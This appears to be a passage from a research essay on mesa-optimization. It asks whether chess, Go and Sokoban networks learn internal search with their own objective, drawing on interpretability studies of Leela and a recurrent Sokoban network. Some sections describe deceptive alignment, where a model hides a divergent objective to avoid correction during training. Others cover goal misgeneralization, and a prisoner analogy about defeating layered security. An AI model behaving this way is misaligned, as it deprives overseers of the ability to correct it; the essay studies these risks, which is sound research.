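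Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a mesa-optimizer might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, become aligned with the base objective. To pursue a proxy, a network needs to model how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through that proxy, it would also need to model how the two are related, and this extra modeling is useless until the network can pursue the proxy.

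### The limit of a single pass

Most of these arguments depend on the network having time to search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computation time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because it favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. They also conjecture that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. But they call such a penalty "a double-edged sword". If a mesa-optimizer does arise, the penalty favours proxies, since modelling the full base objective takes time. A network might keep a proxy that is quick to compute even though it performs slightly worse.

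Distilling a search into one forward pass imposes a restriction of this kind, because the policy has one network evaluation in which to predict a result that took the search hundreds. A fixed limit works somewhat differently from a penalty, since the network runs through all its layers on every position and gains nothing by finishing early. The pressure arises because looking ahead and recognizing patterns compete for those layers.

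The toy model can include this limit as a cap on x. Suppose one pass has room for at most 3 bits of search, and the cost is again the original f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, the cap lowers the total only from 102.5 bits to 102.1. With 1,000 kinds, it lowers the total from 31.6 bits to 4.0. The network still does best in both cases by using all 3 bits, so the incentive to search remains, but in a varied task the cap removes most of the benefit.

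AlphaGo Zero's raw network is much weaker than the complete program, which is consistent with this view. But this is weak evidence, because a network that relied entirely on patterns could also be that much weaker.

The argument then supports, at most, the claim that AlphaZero's policy network does a short look-ahead that ranks outcomes by proxies for winning. If the proxies stopped predicting wins, the effect would be clearest when the network played without the hand-written search, which could otherwise correct its moves.

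*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* questions whether the policy network searches at all. In the discussion under the essay, however, its author suggests that a network trained to imitate a search's results might fail in similar ways to the search in unfamiliar situations. If so, the network would not be safe in those situations just because it lacks an inner optimizer.

### What a long chain of thought changes

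A reasoning model runs its network once for every token it writes, and each run can draw on the text so far. A 10,000-token solution gives it 10,000 passes in sequence and a written record of intermediate results. This relaxes the time limit and supplies the memory that AlphaZero's network lacks. The training tasks are also much more varied than the positions of one board game. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that the more computation a model has at run time, the more likely it is to be a mesa-optimizer. By that standard, reasoning models are much better candidates than AlphaZero's policy.

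However, most reasoning models, including R1-Zero, have no search to imitate. The toy model still applies, because it assumes only that training selects for performance, but there is less reason to expect that the learned search would resemble a tree search or use the same scoring rule. Stream of Search comes closer to combining imitation with room to search, because it trains a model on written records of searches, including their dead ends.

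A language model might also learn some ability to search before any reinforcement learning. People plan and choose, so a model that predicts their writing may have to represent planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse the same machinery for its own planning. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger described a model that considers several ways to continue a text and evaluates them before it predicts the next word. He thought this was less likely than in reinforcement learning, but not unlikely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also lists next-word prediction as a kind of training that can produce a mesa-optimizer.

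More time also reduces the need for crude proxies. When solving an equation, a model with one pass might have to favour answers that resemble correct ones from training, whereas a model that can write thousands of tokens can check its answer by substituting it back in. By the paper's reasoning, a long chain of thought should therefore make an inner search more likely and make it easier for that search to use an objective close to the base objective. It would not guarantee a close match, because different objectives could still lead to the same answers on the training problems.

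A model that has a different objective from the one training rewards could work out what training rewards and perform well so that training will not change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. AlphaZero's network is a poor candidate for it because its input is a board position, which contains no information about being in training. Language models are better candidates because their training data includes text about how developers train language models.

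A length penalty like the one in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training partly restores the time limit. Unlike a network's fixed depth, it is a true time penalty, so both effects of such a penalty should apply. If the argument is right, the model should rely more on heuristics learned in training when it runs at low effort, where the penalty is heavier, than at high effort. When it does compare options, it should judge them by standards that take less computation to apply.

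## The view that imitating search produces heuristics without a separate objective

A policy network might learn to reproduce a search's answers without learning to search. On this view, AlphaZero's network holds a large collection of heuristics, which are rules that choose a move from features of the position without comparing where different moves lead. The search tried the options during training, and the heuristics preserve what it found. Training to win explains why the network has these heuristics, but no part of the network has to represent winning as a goal.

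### How far heuristics can go

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this view in comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of "Risks from Learned Optimization" that uses chess to argue that a network could learn to search internally. He suspected that a big enough network, trained with roughly all the world's computing power at the time, could play chess well using a very large collection of heuristics. He thought AlphaZero's network might already do so without its tree search.

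He also argued that the best programs at any level of computation still use search because anyone can strengthen a heuristic player, however good its heuristics are, by putting a small hand-written search on top of it.

Shah added that AlphaZero's search has a perfect simulator because the program knows the rules of the game. The developers of the leading Dota 2 and StarCraft programs did not use AlphaZero's method, and most of the optimization seemed to happen in training. MuZero later weakened this point by searching successfully with a learned model.

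One of the paper's authors replied that the question was one of degree, since heuristics can do fairly well in a varied environment but search does better. Shah made the stronger claim that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, even if adding a search would improve it further. He also suspected that if a current network did something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way would stop doing so.

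### A game played through hashes

Another commenter invented a game to refute him. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. The game starts with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the string, then replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash. After 10 turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the string is 1. Players can't tell who is ahead by looking at the string, so there is no pattern on which to base a rule of thumb.

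A table could still solve this version, because there are only 1,023 positions in which someone has to move. The commenter therefore suggested an alternative with one player and a random starting string. A player who never computes the hashes can only guess, and wins 50% of these games. A player who works out both results of the last move wins 75%, because that is the chance that at least one of two random bits is 1. Looking two moves ahead raises this to 94%, and three moves ahead to 99.6%.

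Shah agreed that some tasks were like this, but said he had meant "realistic" tasks, a term he could not yet define. That makes his claim hard to test. Chess lies somewhere between tic-tac-toe and the hash game, since its patterns help but have many exceptions.

In the same discussion, a parent described how their child played logic puzzles. The child began each new game by trial and error, often backtracking, and gradually learned to recognize solutions at a glance. When the puzzles changed, the child went back to trial and error. If AlphaZero's network has learned only to recognize solutions, it cannot use trial and error when it plays an unfamiliar position without the hand-written search.

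### A grandmaster with one second to move

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics rather than working through a tree of variations. Years of play shaped those heuristics, including many slow calculations in earlier games, and the resulting move approximates what a search would recommend.

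The essay gives a reason to expect the same of networks. MCTS repeats one procedure many times, but a feed-forward network passes information through each layer only once, so it would need copies of the procedure in successive layers. A network with n layers might fit n steps of MCTS, and heuristics would probably use the space better. Networks can also pack many features into the same activations, which lets one layer apply many heuristics at once. A commenter objected that a layer that can do so much at once may also have room for a copy of a search step. One of the essay's authors replied that they were very uncertain about the argument from space.

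The essay predicts a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts. For example, one layer might narrow down the options and a later layer might rate those that remain. It calls this a weak form of mesa-optimization that grows gradually as models become more powerful. Shah expected the opposite trend, at least for tree search.

### Whether training selects for search

The grandmaster analogy fits the argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that searching wastes a network's limited capacity. Its author, Ivan Vendrov, suggests that people expect search anyway because of how they write programs. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so programmers prefer short programs, and the shortest program is often one that searches for the answer. Vendrov argues that gradient descent favours short descriptions only weakly, if at all.

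Vendrov also rejects the comparison with human evolution. A genome is small, so it has to encode the brain compactly, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. He thinks training favours networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions.

Critics objected to Vendrov's idea of search, by which he means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, pointed out that people rarely plan this way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free slot in their calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing complete plans and comparing them. johnswentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that can take in a wide range of goals and return a plan for each.

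A search process needs heuristics, but it can generate them itself by ignoring most of a problem's constraints and solving what is left. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which a path-finding program can use to choose which routes to try first. The process can also call itself on smaller problems. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Training on varied tasks might therefore favour one reusable planner that takes its goal as an input.

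Vendrov replied that this had moved him "substantially" towards expecting such planners, despite the computation they require. But he thought self-calling was an advantage only for recurrent networks, not for transformers. He also still rejected the argument from compression. He reasoned that if large networks had much shorter descriptions, researchers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 they managed about a factor of two before performance dropped sharply. Another commenter answered that a factor of two was already a lot, and that small weights and short descriptions might be related.

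The dispute is partly about what "search" means. One of Vendrov's critics was sure that AlphaZero's policy network searches, while Vendrov, who defined the word more narrowly, expected that it does not. *Searching for Search* concludes that researchers don't yet know what the word covers. Whether a network has a separate objective doesn't depend on how many candidates it considers. A planner that takes its goal as an input has one even if it considers only a single plan, whereas a heuristic that links a board pattern directly to a move does not.

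### Systems without two clean parts

Shah also claimed that a capable system may not divide into an objective and a general ability to pursue it. He observed that people do well in unfamiliar situations without one fixed objective. For example, someone may want a family, then decide that a life of public service would be more fulfilling. A trained network might similarly have broad abilities but no single objective that determines what it does off-distribution.

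Another commenter asked whether such a system would be more efficient than one with two clean parts. If it were not, developers might be able to enforce the division with tools that inspect a network's internals. Shah suspected that the messier design was more efficient, mostly because evolution had produced it in humans and animals, but he was not sure. He did not know which design would be safer.

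Tom Everitt, who studies how an agent's objective creates incentives, questioned whether the difference between a mesa-objective and a behavioral objective matters. In a comment on the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", he gave the example of a tree that behaves as if it were maximizing the sunlight on its leaves. This description predicts the tree's behavior whether or not the tree does any internal search. A trained DQN similarly behaves as if it were maximizing its score.

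Everitt gave two reasons to doubt that the mesa-objective predicts behavior off-distribution better than the behavioral objective does. First, the behavioral objective can also be a good predictor, since the DQN will keep pursuing reward in new situations as long as its value estimates remain accurate there. Second, the mesa-objective can be a poor predictor. If an agent runs MCTS on a learned model of its environment to maximize expected reward, the model may predict the wrong outcomes in unfamiliar situations. The agent will then choose actions that earn little reward, which someone who knew only its objective would not have predicted.

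One of the paper's authors replied that any description of a system as pursuing an objective will be wrong in some situations, and that knowing how the system works helps predict which ones. A system that makes decisions by evaluating X is likely to fail where that evaluation becomes disconnected from the rest of the system, for instance because the learned model is wrong. A description based only on behavior does not explain why the behavior was consistent in training, so it is little help in predicting when the consistency will end.

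"It plays to win" describes almost all of KataGo's games, but it wouldn't help someone predict the cyclic attack. A person looking for weaknesses can do better by knowing that KataGo's search maximizes a learned estimate of a position's value, which is a reason to look for positions where the estimate is wrong. This works because programmers put the estimate in a known part of the program. If Shah is right about policy networks, they may have no such part, and a description of their behavior may be the best available.

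The author also thought that a DQN might count as an optimizer after all. It picks the action with the highest estimated value, and training makes those estimates predict reward, so they come close to representing its objective. An agent trained with PPO learns to act well without having to represent an objective, and Everitt agreed that a PPO agent might have been a better example. In AlphaZero's network, the output v resembles the DQN's estimates and the output p resembles a PPO agent's policy.

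### Whether the absence of an objective is reassuring

A network without a separate objective can still pursue the wrong goal competently. In *malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett imagines a lunar lander trained only with red landing pads, a setup that resembles the maze with red doors. The lander learns three rules, and no part of it compares plans. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings, and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. On a mission with a blue pad and a red crater, it steers skilfully into the crater.

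In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when a policy stays capable outside its training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem without the assumptions about internal structure that Hubinger and colleagues made.

Hubinger accepted that simple agents could fail like the lander, but he tentatively thought that an agent would need search to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett had argued that an agent could gain such capabilities by calling powerful subroutines, such as a route planner, while simple rules decided which one to run. Hubinger saw this as just an optimizer whose objective had several cases, and he expected interpretability tools to be able to read a list of cases. He worried more about an objective that changes in a feedback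 loop with the agent's own optimization, as human objectives seem to. Shah expects a system close to this kind.

Even a network that consists mostly of heuristics could be dangerous because of the part that doesn't. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, another of Barnett's essays, illustrated this with three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol never plans an escape but would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends one hour working on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security and each is 90% reliable, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five open. The prison has to treat Bob like Alice, because he too will look for a way to make all five fail at once.

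In the same discussion, a coauthor of "Risks from Learned Optimization" was happy to drop the claim that capable agents are optimizers, and considered it more important that a system's goals can differ from the reward used to select it in training. Shah agrees about this danger, so he disagrees with the paper mainly about such a system's internal structure and which remedies would work.

One possible remedy, which johnswentworth calls retargeting the search, is to find where a planner takes in its goal and substitute a better one. In AlphaZero, negating the values is enough to reverse the search's preferences. Barnett pointed out that a tool for extracting a network's objective will work poorly if the network has no explicit objective. Each of the lander's three rules would need correcting, and a large network might have millions of overlapping heuristics with no list of which ones respond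 to red.

Vendrov gives one reason to prefer heuristics anyway. He suspects that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new situations.

### What each side predicts

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* proposes testing small networks on the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 66, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth 50 each. A simple heuristic takes the item with the highest value per kilogram and ends up with 66, because nothing else fits. An exact method finds the pair worth 100. The essay predicts that trained networks will learn heuristics that borrow parts of the exact methods programmers use, rather than rediscover those methods in full. One of its authors wrote that finding an exact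 method inside a network would change their view quite a bit.

A commenter thought that researchers had already found something similar. Garg and colleagues gave a 12-layer transformer examples of an unknown function in its prompt, and it predicted new values about as well as a small network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. In other work, a probe recovered the weights of a fitted linear model from a transformer's activations. The probe did better in later layers, as if the transformer were refining a solution step by step. One of the essay's authors found these results inconclusive. They also concern fitting a function to data, which differs from choosing actions to reach a goal.

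The two views make different predictions about a trained network:

| Test | Learned search with its own objective | Heuristics without a separate objective |
|---|---|---|
| Examine how it solves knapsacks, mazes or chess positions | The same step recurs in several layers | Different shortcuts handle different situations |
| Compare chess and Go in one general model | Both games use shared planning machinery | Each game uses its own circuits |
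| Train a larger network in the same way | It searches further ahead | By Shah's guess, any tree search disappears |
| Alter the part that seems to represent the goal | Choices change consistently across situations | Only some choices change |
| Present an unfamiliar position | It works out a new answer, if its model of the game still holds | It gives the answer that suits the most similar familiar pattern |

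A short look-ahead of two or three moves would be harder to interpret. It would be evidence that the network isn't made only of heuristics, but *Clarifying mesa-optimization* allows for search-like parts of limited depth. To show that the network also has a separate objective, researchers would have to find what it uses to rank the positions it looks ahead to, and show that changing this redirects its choices.

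## Whether networks trained on search results look ahead internally

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design. Its network learns from the output of a search. Anyone can download the network, run it without the search and alter one part at a time. In difficult positions, the network represents moves that lie two turns ahead, and its choice of move depends on these representations. It is less clear whether the network also searches internally, because people easily confuse three different findings.

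Suppose a chess player can sacrifice a knight to force a capture that lets a rook give checkmate. A player who has the rook move in mind before moving the knight is representing a future move. A player who also works out what would follow a quiet pawn move has more than one line to compare. Either player might still reject the sacrifice out of habit, because sacrifices usually lose. A player who chooses by evaluation takes whichever line ends in the better position, so a change in that position would change the choice. Only this way of choosing requires a standard for ranking outcomes, which Hubinger and colleagues call an objective.

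### Leela's network and the test positions

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network, which amounts to one step of the distillation that AlphaZero repeats. A slightly smaller version is rated above 2600 on Lichess without any search.

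The network is a transformer that gives each of the 64 squares its own set of activations. It scores a move using only the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares involved in those moves, so they looked for it there.

They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. To find positions that rules of thumb handle badly, they used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network assigned each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less and the strong network assigned each at least 50%. The weak network also had to assign the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles met these conditions.

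These filters favour sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually capturing the piece. The effects that Jenner and colleagues found are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles. Their results therefore show what the network can do in sharp positions but give little evidence of how often it does the same in an ordinary game.

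In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, delivering checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

### Three lines of evidence

Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on the information stored in one place. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, such as one with a pawn removed. They then reran the puzzle with the activations for one square, in one layer, copied from the altered board. They chose alterations that pushed the strong network's probability for the correct move below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's output, so the boards differed in a way that the weak network did not detect.

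In layer 10, the square where the third move lands was unusually important. Replacing its activations lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. That largest reduction averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability from 50% to 37%.

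They then traced how this information travels through the transformer's attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often links the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this link to zero cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million such links. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

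Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. For example, 29 "rook heads" mostly link squares that a rook could travel between. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues cut the links out of its landing square in all the rook heads, which should hide what a rook there would attack. They kept the link to the rook's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. They did the same for knights and bishops, using puzzles whose lines continue after the third move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting links in the heads for other pieces, or around a random square, had little effect.

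The last line of evidence is a probe that predicts the third move's landing square from the network's activations and the first move's landing square. It was 92% accurate on activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

A heuristic could explain some of these results. A network that had memorized a common mating pattern might mark the square where the mate falls without working out any moves. The experiment on piece-movement heads is harder to explain that way, because the choice depended on what a piece would attack from a square it had not yet reached. But every puzzle has one clearly best line, so these experiments cannot show whether the network compared that line with another. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and did not identify the algorithm behind the look-ahead.

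### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on this network to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of move in most types of five-move puzzle. In 2,200 longer puzzles, a probe found the seventh move's landing square with low accuracy, though more often than a probe on a random network did. The seventh move therefore appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

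Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 responded strongly when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player's next move landed elsewhere. It responded whether this pattern began with the first, third or fifth move, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism along a line of play. But it did not respond when the player moved to the square where the opponent had just landed. MCTS would treat both cases alike, so the network's look-ahead seems more specialized than the search it learned from.

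To test for competing lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore represents how both lines continue, and both continuations affect its choice of first move.

That is weaker than showing that the network compares the moves, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Lowering one move's score therefore raises the probabilities of the others, even if the network scores each move separately. Cruz found that the layer 12 head carries information along each line independently. He also says he cannot determine whether the behavior is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

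Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this separation in BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke the network's computation into features, many of which respond to something a chess player would recognize, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. They then listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves in a position. The two lists overlapped by 7.05% on average, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. The overlap was only 1.63% where the network strongly favoured one move.

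In those confident positions, switching off an earlier feature changed later features on the same list by 67.1% on average, but those on the other list by only 1.8%. BT4 seems to process candidate moves in parallel, with little exchange between them until it turns their scores into probabilities. Some of this separation comes from the network's design, which calculates each move's score from that move's own two squares. The final step favours the highest score, but a score could add up patterns for and against a move without measuring how good the resulting position is.

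### Correct moves that later layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and showed that it can represent a winning line and still choose another move. They read a policy from each layer by switching off all later layers' contributions and applying the network's usual output step. These policies play increasingly well through the layers. In a tournament, the policy from the second-to-last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

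The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer's policy had the solution, but later layers replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and their percentages imply there were about 450, or roughly two in five of the failures. Forgetting is more common in hard positions. When they applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to a larger collection, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and 8,648 that it forgets.

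The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and the correct move gives check in 76.9%. The network instead plays a quiet move, with no check or capture, in 68.3%. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

Look-ahead still works in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three kinds of experiment and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could identify the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the single link in layer 12 lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of that small probability came from look-ahead.

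Something else must therefore outweigh it. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers shift towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference was responsible, they added a direction to the activations in layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated the direction from ordinary positions, not from puzzles. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Adding random directions helped much less.

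When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so a bad training target does not explain the network's preference for safety in these positions. If such positions had come up in training, distillation would have pulled the network towards the solution. The network seems to have learned a preference that suits most positions and to apply it even where a search would reject it.

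In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's move, so the policy's move can differ from the one that the network's own evaluations support. These ratings were not necessarily available to the policy, because calculating them takes a separate run of the network on each resulting position.

Lin and colleagues found an even simpler failure in BT4. White could give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they switched off the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%. A one-move search that scored checkmate as a win would have found the move regardless of what stood on g2.

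These failures are evidence that Leela's policy doesn't consistently choose moves by evaluating where lines of play lead, but they don't show that it never does. The final layer alone adds about 600 Elo points to its play, so the heuristics that hide some solutions are useful overall.

### Strong chess without an external search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's evaluations and measured only how well it plays. In a tournament among chess programs, their largest model was rated 2,299, about the same as Leela's policy network (2,292) and far above AlphaZero's policy network (1,777), but below AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move (2,470). The transformer's strength alone cannot show whether it looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles their version of Leela in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too.

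As in tic-tac-toe, a network that recognizes a pattern can play the same move as one that looks ahead. Unfamiliar positions can reveal a difference, but a network that has learned enough patterns could handle many of those too.

A transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, so in one experiment Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Accuracy on 1,000 puzzles was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Apart from the odd drop between 2 and 4 layers, depth helped up to a point, but this may not reflect search, because extra layers also allow a network to build complicated patterns from simpler ones. The lack of improvement beyond 16 layers is not clear evidence against search either, because the deepest network also had narrower layers.

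Which layers a network uses can also depend on the strength of the player it imitates. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves at different skill levels. Maia-3 uses deeper attention layers when the skill setting is higher. The paper compares this with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead, although a deeper layer does not necessarily represent a later move.

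*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the model Ruoss and colleagues trained falls close to amateur strength at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. This suggests that the model relies heavily on familiar positions. But a model that searched internally might fail in the same way, because it would judge the positions its search reached using evaluations learned from ordinary chess. KataGo, a Go program, runs a real search and still loses when its evaluations are wrong.

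Studies of the concepts in AlphaZero's own network also leave the question open. Sandmann and colleagues describe how Thomas McGrath and others trained linear probes on AlphaZero's activations to find human chess concepts, such as king safety. Lin and colleagues mention later work that found concepts specific to the machine and taught them to people. A network could use king safety either in a rule of thumb or to evaluate the position at the end of a line of moves, so finding the concept in the activations is not evidence for or against look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues note that these studies did not test for look-ahead.

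The evidence from Leela applies to AlphaZero only by analogy, because AlphaZero's network is convolutional and needs several layers to carry information across the board.

### Planning without a search to imitate

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied DRC, a recurrent network that plays the game well and updates its memory three times before each action. It learned from the game's rewards through reinforcement learning, without search results to imitate or a separate model of the rules.

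Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the board itself. Together, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

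To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. Using the directions the probes had found, they edited the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer they edited, the network then solved 90–99% of the player levels and 56–81% of the box levels by the long route. With random directions, the figures were 28–34% and 4–32%.

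The plans also improve when the network has more time before it moves. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time these plans appeared in its memory.

The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker. It consists of examples from individual levels in which the network starts to form a route that is blocked or unnecessarily difficult and then replaces it.

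*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces how a plan develops by examining the weights of a network with the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square. Many of these are path channels, which stand for a direction of movement. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

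1. Weights that read the board place high numbers next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Small filters, called plan extension kernels, lengthen a path by one square at a time. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Weaker filters let a path turn when it cannot continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters pass these back along the path and erase it, which allows another path to develop.
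4. Where paths in different directions compete for a square, each suppresses the others until only the strongest remains.

Several interventions support this account. The network's solve rate fell by 57.6% when the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, but by only 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which directions suppress one another left both routes active. Strengthening the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 allowed the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same kinds of kernels.

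The research organization FAR AI reports on the page for its paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network's plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits itself.

The Sokoban network extends many paths at once from both ends, whereas MCTS only works forwards. Nobody gave the network examples of this procedure, so rewards alone can produce planning when a task requires it.

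Leela's look-ahead might come from imitating a search, but it might also come from the difficulty of chess, in which case a similar network could learn it from other training signals. The comparison shows that lacking a search to imitate is not, by itself, a reason to think that a model such as R1-Zero cannot plan.

However, the two cases differ in more than their training. DRC can update its memory repeatedly, and Sokoban's rules are local, so one small filter can represent a push to the right anywhere on the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, which suggests that memory helps but is not essential. A cleaner comparison would be to train three copies of one network on the same chess positions, one with visit counts, one with human moves and one with rewards. If the copies were equally strong but the one trained on visit counts depended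 more on future moves, the likely reason would be that it had learned to imitate the search.

### What remains to be shown

The evidence for each network stops at a different point.

| Network | Training signal | Represents future moves | Compares several lines | Chooses by evaluating where they lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Results of searches | Yes, in hard puzzles, and its choice depends on them | Two lines can affect the choice, perhaps only through their final scores | Not shown, and often fails to in forgotten puzzles |
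| AlphaZero's network | Results of searches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's evaluations | Unknown | Outside code compares single moves; unknown inside the network | Outside code does, for single moves; unknown inside the network |
| DRC in Sokoban | Rewards from the game | Yes, and its actions depend on them | Yes, competing routes suppress one another | Partly, since it drops blocked routes |

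The last entry for Sokoban is the most disputed, because the argument for calling this network a mesa-optimizer treats the numbers in its path channels as a value function. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but those numbers do not reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses a short route because the two ends of that route meet sooner. *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*, a post from FAR AI, also calls the network a mesa-optimizer but adds that it may not behave as a utility maximizer.

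*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an even simpler network, which marks dead ends until only the route between two points remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", although it can only connect two points, so the label can imply very little about what a network can do.

To test whether Leela compares lines, researchers could return to puzzles with two good first moves, which begin lines A and B. They would damage the network's information about how line B continues, then check whether line A's score changes relative to the scores of moves in neither line, using the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. If the network scores each line separately, A's relative score should stay the same. A change would mean that the two lines interact inside the network.

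To test whether a network evaluates lines, researchers would need to change how a line ends without changing its moves. They could alter the board to give the king an escape square, so that the rook move at the end of line A is still legal but no longer mates, or to add a defender that can capture the rook. They would then copy only the activations from the square where the line ends. A network that chooses by evaluation should switch to line B whenever A's ending becomes worse than B's, whatever the reason, while one that relies on patterns should respond to only some of these changes.

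The test could use Sokoban levels in which crossing certain squares reduces the reward. After training on such levels, a network with a learned value function should have weaker activations along high-penalty routes, and writing a false penalty into its memory should make it choose another route. If the network still chose the first route to connect, whatever the penalty, it would be planning without ranking its plans by reward.

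## Whether written reasoning does the work of tree search

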